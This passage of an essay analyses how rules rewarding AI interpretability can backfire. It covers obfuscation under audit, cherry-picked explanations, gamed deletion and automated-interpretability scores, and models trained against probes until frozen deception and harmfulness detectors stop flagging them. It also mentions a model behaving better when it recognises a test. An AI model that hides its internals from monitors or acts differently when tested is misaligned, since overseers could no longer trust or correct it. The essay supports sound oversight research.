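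With 60 days, the developer has to spend all of them on presentation to pass. With 90 days, it could investigate for 60 and spend 30 on presentation, which also comes to 120 points. A developer that didn't care about understanding would spend 60 days on presentation and leave the other 30 unused, while one that did care would investigate for as long as the pass mark allowed. If the regulator then raised the pass mark to 150, hoping for better reports, the developer that cared would have to cut its investigation from 60 days to 30, and a pass mark of 180 would leave it no time to investigate.

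So the tougher standard reduces understanding among the developers who wanted to understand their models. The regulator could lower the pass mark, but a better remedy is to change what earns points. If reviewers tested each claim on prompts they chose themselves, a day of investigation might earn more points than a day of presentation, and a high pass mark would then help. The two kinds of work also conflict less if they support each other. For example, a team that has found the circuit behind a behavior may need little time to draw a good diagram of it.

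### Firms that choose how opaque to be

Holmström and Milgrom's employee wants to look good. The firm in Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, mostly wants to avoid a fine. It runs an algorithm that may break the rules on its own, perhaps without the firm knowing. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, *x*, and how hard to work on compliance, which sets the probability *p* that the algorithm behaves. A regulator audits with probability *m*, and an audit detects misconduct with probability η(*x*), which may depend on how explainable the algorithm is. If the audit finds misconduct, the firm pays a fine *F*. The firm minimizes

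*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) *m* η(*x*) *F*

where *C* is the cost of moving away from the level of explainability the firm would have chosen without regulation, Ψ is the cost of compliance, and the last term is the expected fine. Explainability makes compliance cheaper, because a firm that understands its algorithm can find and fix problems before an auditor arrives. The regulator, for its part, weighs the cost of auditing against the harm that undetected misconduct would do.

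If explainability does not affect how well audits work, audits always lead the firm to invest in explainability. The threat of a fine gives the firm a reason to comply, and explainability lowers the cost of complying. This result counts against the prediction, since a rule enforced by penalties produces real understanding even though the firm cares only about its costs.

The result can reverse when explainability also helps the auditor. Suppose the algorithm breaks the rules with a probability of 20%, the regulator audits half the time and the fine is $100 million. If audits catch 20% of misconduct in the opaque version of the algorithm, the expected fine is $2 million. If they catch 60% in the explainable version, it is $6 million. Explainability is then worth having only if it saves the firm more than $4 million in other costs. Otherwise, the firm keeps its algorithm opaque and may pay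 to make it more opaque, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation. (In the full model, the firm and the regulator also adjust their compliance and auditing.) In the extreme case, where the auditor can detect nothing in the default technology, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator doesn't audit.

Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can either encourage or discourage investment in explainability. A regulator that sees an explainable algorithm can infer that the firm is probably complying and audit it less, which rewards the investment. But the regulator may also be tempted to audit that firm more, because its audits succeed there. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism, and if firms expect it, disclosure can reduce their investment. A regulator could avoid the problem by credibly promising not to single out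 the firms that are easiest to audit. *From black box to glass box*, a later version of Lambin and Raizonville's paper, repeats the warning that audits may encourage the spread of black-box algorithms.

They suggest that where audits backfire, the regulator consider either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability. They admit that a minimum standard requires a precise measure of explainability, which would be vulnerable to the same problems as any score.

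Firms in this model can have more or less explainability, and the regulator may or may not observe how much, but they cannot fake it. The model therefore predicts missing explanations, while the worry about compliance is mainly about misleading ones. Lambin and Raizonville assume that the regulator has to prove misconduct, and they remark at the end that firms would have much stronger reasons to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence. They probably would, but they would also need an explanation to show the regulator, so a plausible one would become valuable even if it was misleading. The European code of practice already puts some of this burden on companies by making them justify their own risk judgments.

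### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a firm can mislead with explanations without faking anything. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who might sue. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and Bordt and colleagues think it can nearly always find one, because post-hoc methods leave it several choices that have no single right answer.

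The bank can choose the explanation method. Four standard methods, applied to the same prediction, disagreed about which facts had mattered most. The bank can also choose the method's settings and the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. In a simple constructed example, changing this reference group moved nearly all the credit for a decision from one feature to another.

The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, two quite different models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. A reasonable-looking explanation also doesn't show that the model learned anything. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations for the same classifier trained on random labels.

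A second kind of explanation tells applicants what would have changed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. A bank could truthfully give the one least likely to raise questions about discrimination.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can check these explanations doesn't need them. To check whether an explanation fits the model, she must be able to run cases through the model and see the results. With that access, she can test directly for discrimination, using cases she chooses, and ignore what the bank says about its model.

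The argument is strong for post-hoc explanations of single decisions about people described by tabular data. Its premises hold less well elsewhere, including the premise that the two sides have opposed interests. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes transparency toward regulators from transparency toward the people a system evaluates. A rejected applicant usually gets one explanation and no chance to test it, while a regulator has experts and will see the same company again next year. Bordt and colleagues themselves observe that a long relationship gives people a reason to explain things correctly, because a false explanation would make others trust them less later.

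Another premise of these models is that no correct explanation exists. There is no single right answer to how much of a loan refusal was due to income and how much to postal code, because it depends on how one divides responsibility between them. But a developer's claim that suppressing a certain feature makes its model misbehave more often is either true or false, and an outside team with enough access can test it. The developer could still choose which true claims to report, but it would have less freedom over their content.

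The advice to ignore explanations and query the model works for a lender's algorithm, which treats an examiner's test case like a real application. A frontier model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done, so internal evidence is still useful for frontier models. But the examiner, not the company, should still design and run the tests, which is the other half of the advice.

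### Regulators that choose the question

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes what a regulator can achieve when it decides what the explanation covers. The regulator can't fully understand a lender's complex model, so it looks at a simple summary, a regression of the model's scores on a few variables. It tells the lender what the regression coefficients must be, and the lender complies but chooses the rest of the model to suit itself.

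Checking only part of a complex algorithm can leave room to cheat, depending on which part is checked. Suppose a company lets a manager use such an algorithm to screen job applicants, but checks only how it treats college degrees. The manager can still penalize résumé gaps, which will disadvantage women if they have more gaps. If the company instead checks how the algorithm treats résumé gaps, it controls the part on which it and the manager disagree.

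Blattner and colleagues generalize this into two kinds of explanation. An agnostic explanation covers the variables that best summarize the model's overall behavior, as many existing tools aim to do. A targeted explanation covers the variables that best capture the disagreement between regulator and firm. They prove that a targeted explanation is the regulator's best choice when the disagreement is over what the model should predict. They also show that the regulator does better by allowing a complex model with a limited explanation than by insisting on a simple, transparent model whenever the disagreement is easier to describe in a few variables than the regulator's ideal model is.

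The test used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The simulated lender built a complex model from 518 variables to predict who would repay, and approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The simulated regulator's goal was to reduce gaps between minority and other applicants, and it could check five variables.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
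|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation nearly closed the gap in approvals, and the model still predicted repayment better than the simple model did. This is evidence against the idea that a firm will always find a way around a partial explanation. The advantage over the agnostic explanation is smaller in average scores than in approvals, though, so some of it may depend on the lender's approval cutoff. In a second test, with a regulator worried about loan losses in a recession, both kinds of explanation reduced the error in bad times and performed about equally well.

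The lender in these simulations is also easy to regulate. It wants accurate predictions and doesn't care about the gap between groups, so it has no reason to use the unchecked part of its model to reopen the gap. A firm that profited from the gap might do that. The regulator also picks the variables and the explanation method, so the lender can't influence how its model is explained. This removes most of the choices that worry Bordt and colleagues, but the lender still chooses the model.

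### Developers that want to understand their own models

Unlike all these firms, a frontier developer has its own reasons to do interpretability research. It wants to find bugs, improve its products and avoid disasters that would hurt it too. Lambin and Raizonville include such private benefits in the firm's costs, so a developer that values understanding chooses a higher level of explainability even without an audit. In their model, a voluntary arrangement like the White House accord would leave each company at about the level it had already chosen.

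In the invented example, a developer like this uses every spare day for investigation. The number of spare days depends on the schedule, and there may be none shortly before a release. If a competitor has just launched a better model, 60 days might become 30. A developer's desire to understand its model therefore protects against wasted effort only when the schedule has slack.

Lambin and Raizonville's model uses a single quantity for what the firm understands and what the auditor can see, which is probably where it fits frontier developers worst. A lender with an opaque algorithm may understand it no better than its regulator does. But a frontier developer can study its AI model thoroughly with probes and interventions, keep the results to itself, and send the regulator a well-made report about something else. The prediction would then be half right, because rewarding the reports would make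 them less informative but wouldn't reduce the developer's own understanding. Giving outside evaluators an AI model's activations, as the European code sometimes does, narrows the gap between what the developer and the evaluators can see. But it also makes audits more effective, which is what gives firms a reason to obfuscate in Lambin and Raizonville's model.

Targeted explanations are also hard to transfer to frontier models. A regulator of lenders can name the disagreement and find variables that track it, because variables such as credit limits are well understood. A regulator of frontier models can name deception as a concern, but it can't yet list the five internal features that best capture it. If it asks the developer to list them, the developer chooses what gets explained, and the method worked because the regulator made that choice.

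The same team at a frontier developer can be in both cooperative and adversarial settings within a few months, so this distinction doesn't sort developers neatly either. Suppose a probe for deception gives an ambiguous result. In March, while the team is still training the model, it will run more experiments to find out what the result means. In June, with the release a week away and the regulator waiting, it may settle for whichever defensible reading lets the release go ahead. Nobody on the team has to be dishonest for this to happen, and the final report might not reveal it. A regulator could look for it by asking for a dated list of every analysis the team ran and comparing it with what the team submitted.

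## Experiments in which explanation scores rise without better explanations

The economic models assume that a developer can raise its score without better understanding its model. Computer scientists have tested this on real explanation scores, mostly with small models. In several experiments, scores rose while the explanations stayed the same, or were high for explanations of networks that had learned nothing. In at least one, researchers optimized explanations hard for a score and they remained fairly good.

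### Deleting words to test an explanation

Faithfulness is hard to score because nobody has a true account of the model's computation to compare an explanation with. Researchers usually test it by deleting words instead. If a feature attribution highlights the words that mattered, deleting them should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it.

Let *f*(*x*) be a classifier's confidence in its answer for a full text *x*. Let *e* be the highlighted words and *x*∖*e* the words left over. In the version that Hsia and colleagues use, the two standard scores are

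comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*∖*e*)

sufficiency = *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x*)

and higher is better for both. Take again the short film review that a classifier rates as positive with a confidence of 0.7. If its confidence falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone give a confidence of, say, 0.9, sufficiency is 0.2. Adding the two scores cancels *f*(*x*) and leaves *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x*∖*e*), here 0.5, so the total can never exceed 1.

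If the classifier's confidence in its rating fell to 0 instead of 0.4 when it saw only the leftover words, comprehensiveness would be 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest possible value for this review. The explanation's score would more than double, even though the classifier would still give the review the same rating and the explanation would highlight the same words.

Hsia and colleagues produced this effect on real data. They altered classifiers so that they behaved differently on cut-up texts and as before on whole ones, then scored four kinds of explanation, each highlighting 10% of the words. Three came from standard attribution methods, and the fourth was a random selection of words. On a collection of film reviews, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

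| Explanation | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score for rating reviews stayed at 92.4. Random words scored far higher on the altered classifier than LIME's explanations did on the original. Sufficiency rose much less on these reviews, because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted words.

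This is possible because the score depends on texts that nobody would write. A review with a tenth of its words missing looks unlike anything in ordinary training data, and the classifier's response to it may be largely unrelated to its response to a normal review. Whoever controls the classifier can therefore change how it responds to the incomplete reviews without changing how it responds to normal ones. The problem also affects honest developers. The original classifier was still 78% confident on average when the highlighted words were removed, which could mean that the explanations had missed important words or that the classifier reacts oddly to fragments.

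Another group had proposed a score called EVAL-X, partly to catch a different trick, in which an explanation encodes the answer instead of giving evidence for it. For instance, a system could highlight a period whenever it classifies a review as positive and a comma whenever it classifies one as negative. EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, and checks whether that model can predict the right answer. Hsia and colleagues built explanations using only the classifier's answer and general word statistics. With ten highlighted words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. This was close enough for the explanations to pass as genuine under the cutoff they used.

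Related work has manipulated the explanations instead of the scores. Hsia and colleagues cite a demonstration that LIME and SHAP can fail to reveal that a model relies on a sensitive trait if someone designed the model to hide it.

### When optimizing for the score does little harm

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, optimized for the same two scores and got a much more encouraging result. They kept the model fixed and searched for the explanation that scored best. The model was a public sentiment classifier, applied to sentences from film reviews that averaged 19 words. For each sentence, the search built a ranking of the words by importance, adding one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at every step.

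The search beat the standard methods on its target, a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over deletions of different sizes. It scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME, 0.58 for SHAP and 0.01 for random rankings. If Goodhart's law applied strongly, these explanations should have done badly on scores they weren't optimized for. Of the four such scores Zhou and Shah tried, the optimized explanations came first on one, where deleting the top 25% of words flipped the classifier's answer, compared with 28% for LIME. They were close to the best on another and in the middle on a third. Random explanations came first on the fourth, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the score.

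They also ran a test with a known right answer. They gave sentences random labels, so the original words were useless for predicting them, and then inserted words such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match the new labels. A classifier trained on these sentences could do well only by relying on the inserted words. The optimized explanations ranked the inserted words at the top every time, as LIME's did. When the insertions were whole sentences, the optimized explanations ranked 92% of the inserted words at the top in one version of the test, compared with 84% for LIME, and 67% in another, compared with 72% for LIME.

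Hsia and colleagues changed the model, so they could choose how it responded to fragments. Zhou and Shah couldn't change theirs, and could raise the score only by finding words whose deletion actually changed the model's output. Their result suggests that a regulator should worry less about developers who optimize explanations for a fixed model than about developers who adjust the model to suit the test. Requiring developers to hand over the finished model before they learn how the regulator will score it would help with the second problem.

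The encouraging result has a weakness because all four of the other scores also work by deleting words, so a model altered to behave strangely on fragments would probably distort them too. The test with inserted words is better evidence because, as Zhou and Shah point out, it uses information that the explanation method doesn't have. They compare it to ordinary tests of accuracy, in which the model doesn't see the correct answers. But the test with inserted words covers only the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant.

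Training can also make deletion tests more meaningful. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that learned by filling in blanks, so a blank in place of a word is a familiar input. They work at Guide Labs, which built the model, and have an interest in showing that this approach works. If the developer is honest, deletion scores for such a model should reflect the missing word more than the strangeness of the text. But a dishonest developer could still train the model to treat blanks in a special way. An experiment might reconcile the two results by freezing a model trained on blanks, then letting an outsider choose the deletions and checking whether high scores still went with finding the planted words.

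### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Mechanistic interpretability has its own scores, which researchers have mostly tested by applying them to something meaningless. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for AI, including saliency maps that barely change when researchers scramble the model's parameters. In one demonstration, a probe could detect the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random parameters. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produced different activations, which was probably enough for the probe.

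A large sparse autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "words about deadlines". A second language model, the grader, uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The grader may predict how strongly the feature activates on each word (simulation), pick out the passages in which the feature is active (detection), or judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature (fuzzing). The description is scored on how accurate the grader's answers are.

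In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this process to a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random parameters, then scored 100 features from each. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were about the same. The score does measure something, because it fell nearly to chance in a control where a trained model received random noise in place of each word.

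The score may mostly measure the text. A random network turns each word into its own pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active for, say, the word "Tuesday" and almost nothing else. The description "the word Tuesday" would then score highly because it accurately describes the feature, but the feature reflects nothing the model learned. A developer could submit thousands of accurate, high-scoring descriptions like this and reveal very little about how its model works.

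Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomized version of the same model and also measure how abstract the features are. Their rough measure of abstractness was how many different words activate a feature. This number tended to rise in later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. They stress that autoencoders may well find meaningful features in trained models, but the average score can't show it. However, two earlier studies, one of a very small language model and one of chess-playing models, did find a clear difference between trained and random networks.

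People have the same difficulty as the automated graders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated either one of a language model's own units or a random direction in its activity. They saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. The sentences that activated a random direction did resemble one another, but the resemblance was no sign that the model used that direction for anything.

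Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the autoencoder random instead of the model. In some versions they fixed its features at random directions or kept them close to random starting points, and in another they randomized which inputs activate each feature. They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
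|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the random versions perform, because each comes from whichever version did best on that measure. An autoencoder with completely fixed random directions scored only about 0.56 on editing. Still, a regulator would probably be impressed by a score of 0.90, but much less so after learning that a partly random autoencoder gets 0.87. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present their random versions as a standard check for new autoencoders and say they aren't judging the whole approach.

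A developer can also get a better score by changing how the scoring works. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random sample of passages, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For one small model, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the texts. Average scores were otherwise fairly stable, but scores for individual features were not. On most of the measures, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A developer could therefore keep drawing samples until it had ten features it liked for a report, and even without such selection, the list would be largely luck. Van der Ben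 and colleagues propose a stability check and a list of details that every report of such scores should include.

Even the test passages can reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 of them, for 500 features of the small language model GPT-2. The site crops each passage that activates a feature so that the most active word is usually in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked scored 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.84. Chen had to reconstruct where the marks had been, but a rule that used only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.97.

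The shortcut doesn't seem to have misled the language models much, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also found that one grader ranked features in a broadly similar order on the cropped passages and on natural text. But when Chen trained a small grader on the cropped passages, a version that never saw any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the version that did. On natural text, the score of the version with descriptions fell by 63%. Of the experiments on automated interpretability here, this comes closest to Goodhart's law, because training on the scoring data taught the grader to rely on the shortcut.

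Chen proposes reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the description. On natural text cut at random points, the larger grader scored 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions shuffled among features. The 0.33 is better evidence than the 0.84, a larger number on a different scale, because a grader can reach 0.33 only by using the description.

### Many circuits for one behavior

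Random baselines can expose an explanation that would fit anything. They help less when several explanations contradict one another but all fit the model perfectly, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

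Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that produce the right answers on their own, and found 85 that did so without error. They then tried to assign a logical step to each unit in a circuit, consistent with how the unit behaved, and found an average of about 536 ways to do it per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate procedures, looked for places where the network might carry them out, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. This second test is demanding because it requires that changing a step inside the network have the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the procedure.

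As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models learn many more tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but they also have many more parts, which may increase it. Nobody can search a large model completely, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

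When many explanations are valid, a developer writing a report can choose among them. Suppose a chatbot's refusals can be explained by a feature for harm or by a list of alarming words, and both explanations match its behavior on every test prompt. The first is more reassuring, so the developer submits it. Now suppose ten explanations fit equally well, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of sounding reassuring. A developer that picks one at random has a 20% chance of submitting a reassuring explanation, while a developer that looks at all ten first can raise that chance to 89%, using only explanations that passed the test.

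The two accounts of refusal make different predictions about a politely worded harmful request. An examiner who knew about both could try such requests and see which account failed, but one who received only the reassuring account would have to think of the alternative independently. A dated list of the developer's analyses would show whether the developer had also found the alternative.

Asking for the simplest circuit would narrow the choice, but in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. It is also hard to see why a circuit should be wrong because it has one more unit than another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts used to define a behavior, which should make no difference, can lead a standard method to a markedly different circuit. The paper proposes a way to find circuits with guaranteed stability, but a stable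 circuit could still be one of many that fit.

Experiments on a model's internals have a related problem. An outside team can check a developer's claim that suppressing a component leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may have several routes to the same output, so another takes over when one stops working. The claim might then be true even though the component normally plays a large part. The paper proposes a wider range of targeted interventions, such as suppressing several components together.

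This may not matter much if, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, an explanation might only need to predict the model's behavior and help people control it. Physicists likewise use different formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions, and this doesn't worry them. Prediction and control would be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a filter will keep working, but not for one who wants to know whether a model refuses because it represents the harm or because it has recognized a test. Those two explanations may fit all the available evidence and differ only in the situation the regulator is worried about.

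### From the laboratory to the firm

These experiments show that people can raise several widely used scores without improving the explanations, but they can't show how often firms would do so. Hsia and colleagues were trying to make a score fail and risked nothing by succeeding. A firm that built a model to behave differently on test inputs would be doing roughly what Volkswagen did in emissions tests, and its engineers would leave code and messages that investigators could find.

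Hsia and colleagues also object to calling all such optimization "gaming". Benchmarks are meant to make people compete, and computer vision improved when researchers competed to reduce errors on a large collection of images. On this view, the problem is a score that people can raise without achieving anything useful, and a regulator who adopts one has little reason to complain when firms raise it within the rules. Hsia and colleagues expect better scores to come from rounds of proposal and criticism, as happened with mathematical definitions of privacy. A regulator would then need to be willing to drop a score once critics had shown it was flawed.

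The experiments with random networks provide a different kind of evidence, because in most of them nobody was under pressure to score well. They show that some of the measures were poor proxies from the start, as medical records were for strokes. An approved set of methods is therefore more likely to include some bad ones. Evasion also becomes cheaper, since a firm has little reason to pay for a better explanation when a partly random one scores nearly as well.

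The experiments also indicate how much freedom a team has to pick a flattering result without committing fraud, for instance by trying three collections of texts and reporting the best result. They don't show whether real teams do this. The best place to look for that is how practitioners choose when their explanations conflict.

An easy check would also have exposed most of the inflated scores. On the altered classifier in the film-review experiment, random words scored 0.65, which should have alerted anyone who scored them. Randomized models, shuffled descriptions and uncropped text provide similar checks for the mechanistic scores. An outsider with access to the model could run all of these checks, and so could a developer before submitting its work. But the developers in these experiments never had a chance to respond to the checks. A developer that knew which checks were coming could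 try to build a model that passed them too.

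## Experiments that train models against interpretability tools

The developer in the refusal example picked a flattering account of its model without changing it. A developer can also change the model until an approved tool gives the result the regulator requires. The report is then accurate, and an outside team that repeats the test will get the same number. The rule has worked if the model has stopped misbehaving, but if only the tool's reading has changed, checking the report won't reveal that the model still misbehaves.

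A fixed toolkit makes the bad outcome more likely. Suppose a regulator publishes a test for deception and leaves it unchanged for three years. A developer trains many versions of a model and drops those that fail the test rather than submitting them. Nobody intends to fool the test, but any deception it misses remains after every round. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection, since repeatedly removing the bad behavior that tools catch leaves behind the kinds they can't.

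### Keeping the versions that pass

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that dropping models that fail a test is still much safer than training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of a developer's models are aligned, meaning they have the goals the developer intended. Aligned models pass the test 90% of the time, and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains its models to pass, and misaligned models need only a small change to do so, nearly every model will pass, and a model that passes will have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

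Selection helps less when the test is weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The calculation treats each model as an independent draw, so the number of failures before a pass makes no difference. Real developers use their failures to decide what to try next, which brings selection closer to training. Their attempts may also succeed or fail together, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. With the original numbers, 18% of versions should pass. If the first pass comes on the twentieth version, perhaps few of the developer's ideas work and the result is a false pass. A regulator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested, which a report on the final model might not include.

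### Frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen studied the more dangerous case, in which models are trained to satisfy probes and get no other signal of what good behavior is. To study harmfulness, they used two chat models that comply with dangerous requests: Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which never learned to refuse. To study honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

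The probe gives each word or word fragment in an answer a score *z*, which is positive if the activations look harmful. In the version with one probe, training minimized

average of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β × KL

A fragment that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum being averaged, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. KL measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have drifted from its original answers, or from reference answers, and β sets the weight of this drift. A model can lower the first term by writing harmless answers, or by representing harmful answers in a way that the probe scores as harmless.

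The researchers built the harmfulness probes from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In the frozen version of the experiment, they left the probe unchanged for 50 training steps. In the updated version, they ran the same labelled answers through the changed model after every step and adjusted the probe to the new activations. They also tried a detector that combined 16 probes and raised an alarm if any one of them did.

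With frozen probes, the probe term fell to zero, its best possible value. But for every model and type of probe, average harmfulness on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' activations had shifted so far that the frozen probes no longer flagged harmful answers. A developer could have reported the probe's result accurately even though the model still helped with dangerous requests.

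Training against updated probes changed the behavior itself. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the versions the researchers selected kept at least 95% of the original models' general ability. Qwen's honesty score, which measures how often the model avoids contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. These figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best versions using the same 100 prompts they used to measure the results, but the gains look too large for that to explain them.

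After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and measured how often the probes ranked a harmful example above a harmless one (guessing would score 0.5).

| Training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For dishonesty, new probes scored 0.98–0.99 after training with updated probes, compared with 0.99 before. Updating the probes did no more damage here than freezing them, although training against a new probe at every step might have been expected to make the model unreadable to all probes. Even after training with frozen probes, a new probe could still find the information in the activations.

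This is good evidence against the claim that training on a tool necessarily makes a model's internals unreadable, but the new probes were given a fairly easy test. The researchers tested them mostly on prepared answers, so a high score shows that the model still represents harmful text differently from harmless text. Catching a model that conceals its own intentions could be harder. On the prompts used to measure honesty, new probes scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after it.

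The less harmful answers also weren't always good. The Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and outright refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions. Many responses were garbled, especially from Mistral. Garbled answers count as successes on a harmfulness score, so the researchers needed to sort the answers into types to see what had improved. Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and the model became more likely to challenge false premises.

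### How the training method changes the result

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using probes to make a small model less toxic. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they trained it to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. They identified these two replies using either an ordinary classifier that read the text or probes that read the activations. Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23% of the time.

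| Judge | Toxic replies after training | Score of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

Probes worked best on the models that Wehner and Fritz had trained with probes, and worst on the model they had trained without them. They attribute this to preference learning: when a probe determines which of two replies the model should learn to prefer, training rewards the model for keeping the distinction that the probe detects.

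The other method trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing it whenever a frozen probe classified its activations as toxic. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty helped only slightly. The single probe used in training scored 0.94 afterwards, compared with 0.97 after training without the penalty. New probes scored 0.97. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once, on a model with 1 billion parameters, and describe the results as noisy, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

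The result for the text classifier suggests that a tool can become less accurate even if nobody trains against it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, describes a clearer case from Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models, without using a probe, on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and the scores of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to that kind of task scored 1.00. A regulator who kept using the old probes would have had a useless test even if every developer had acted in good faith.

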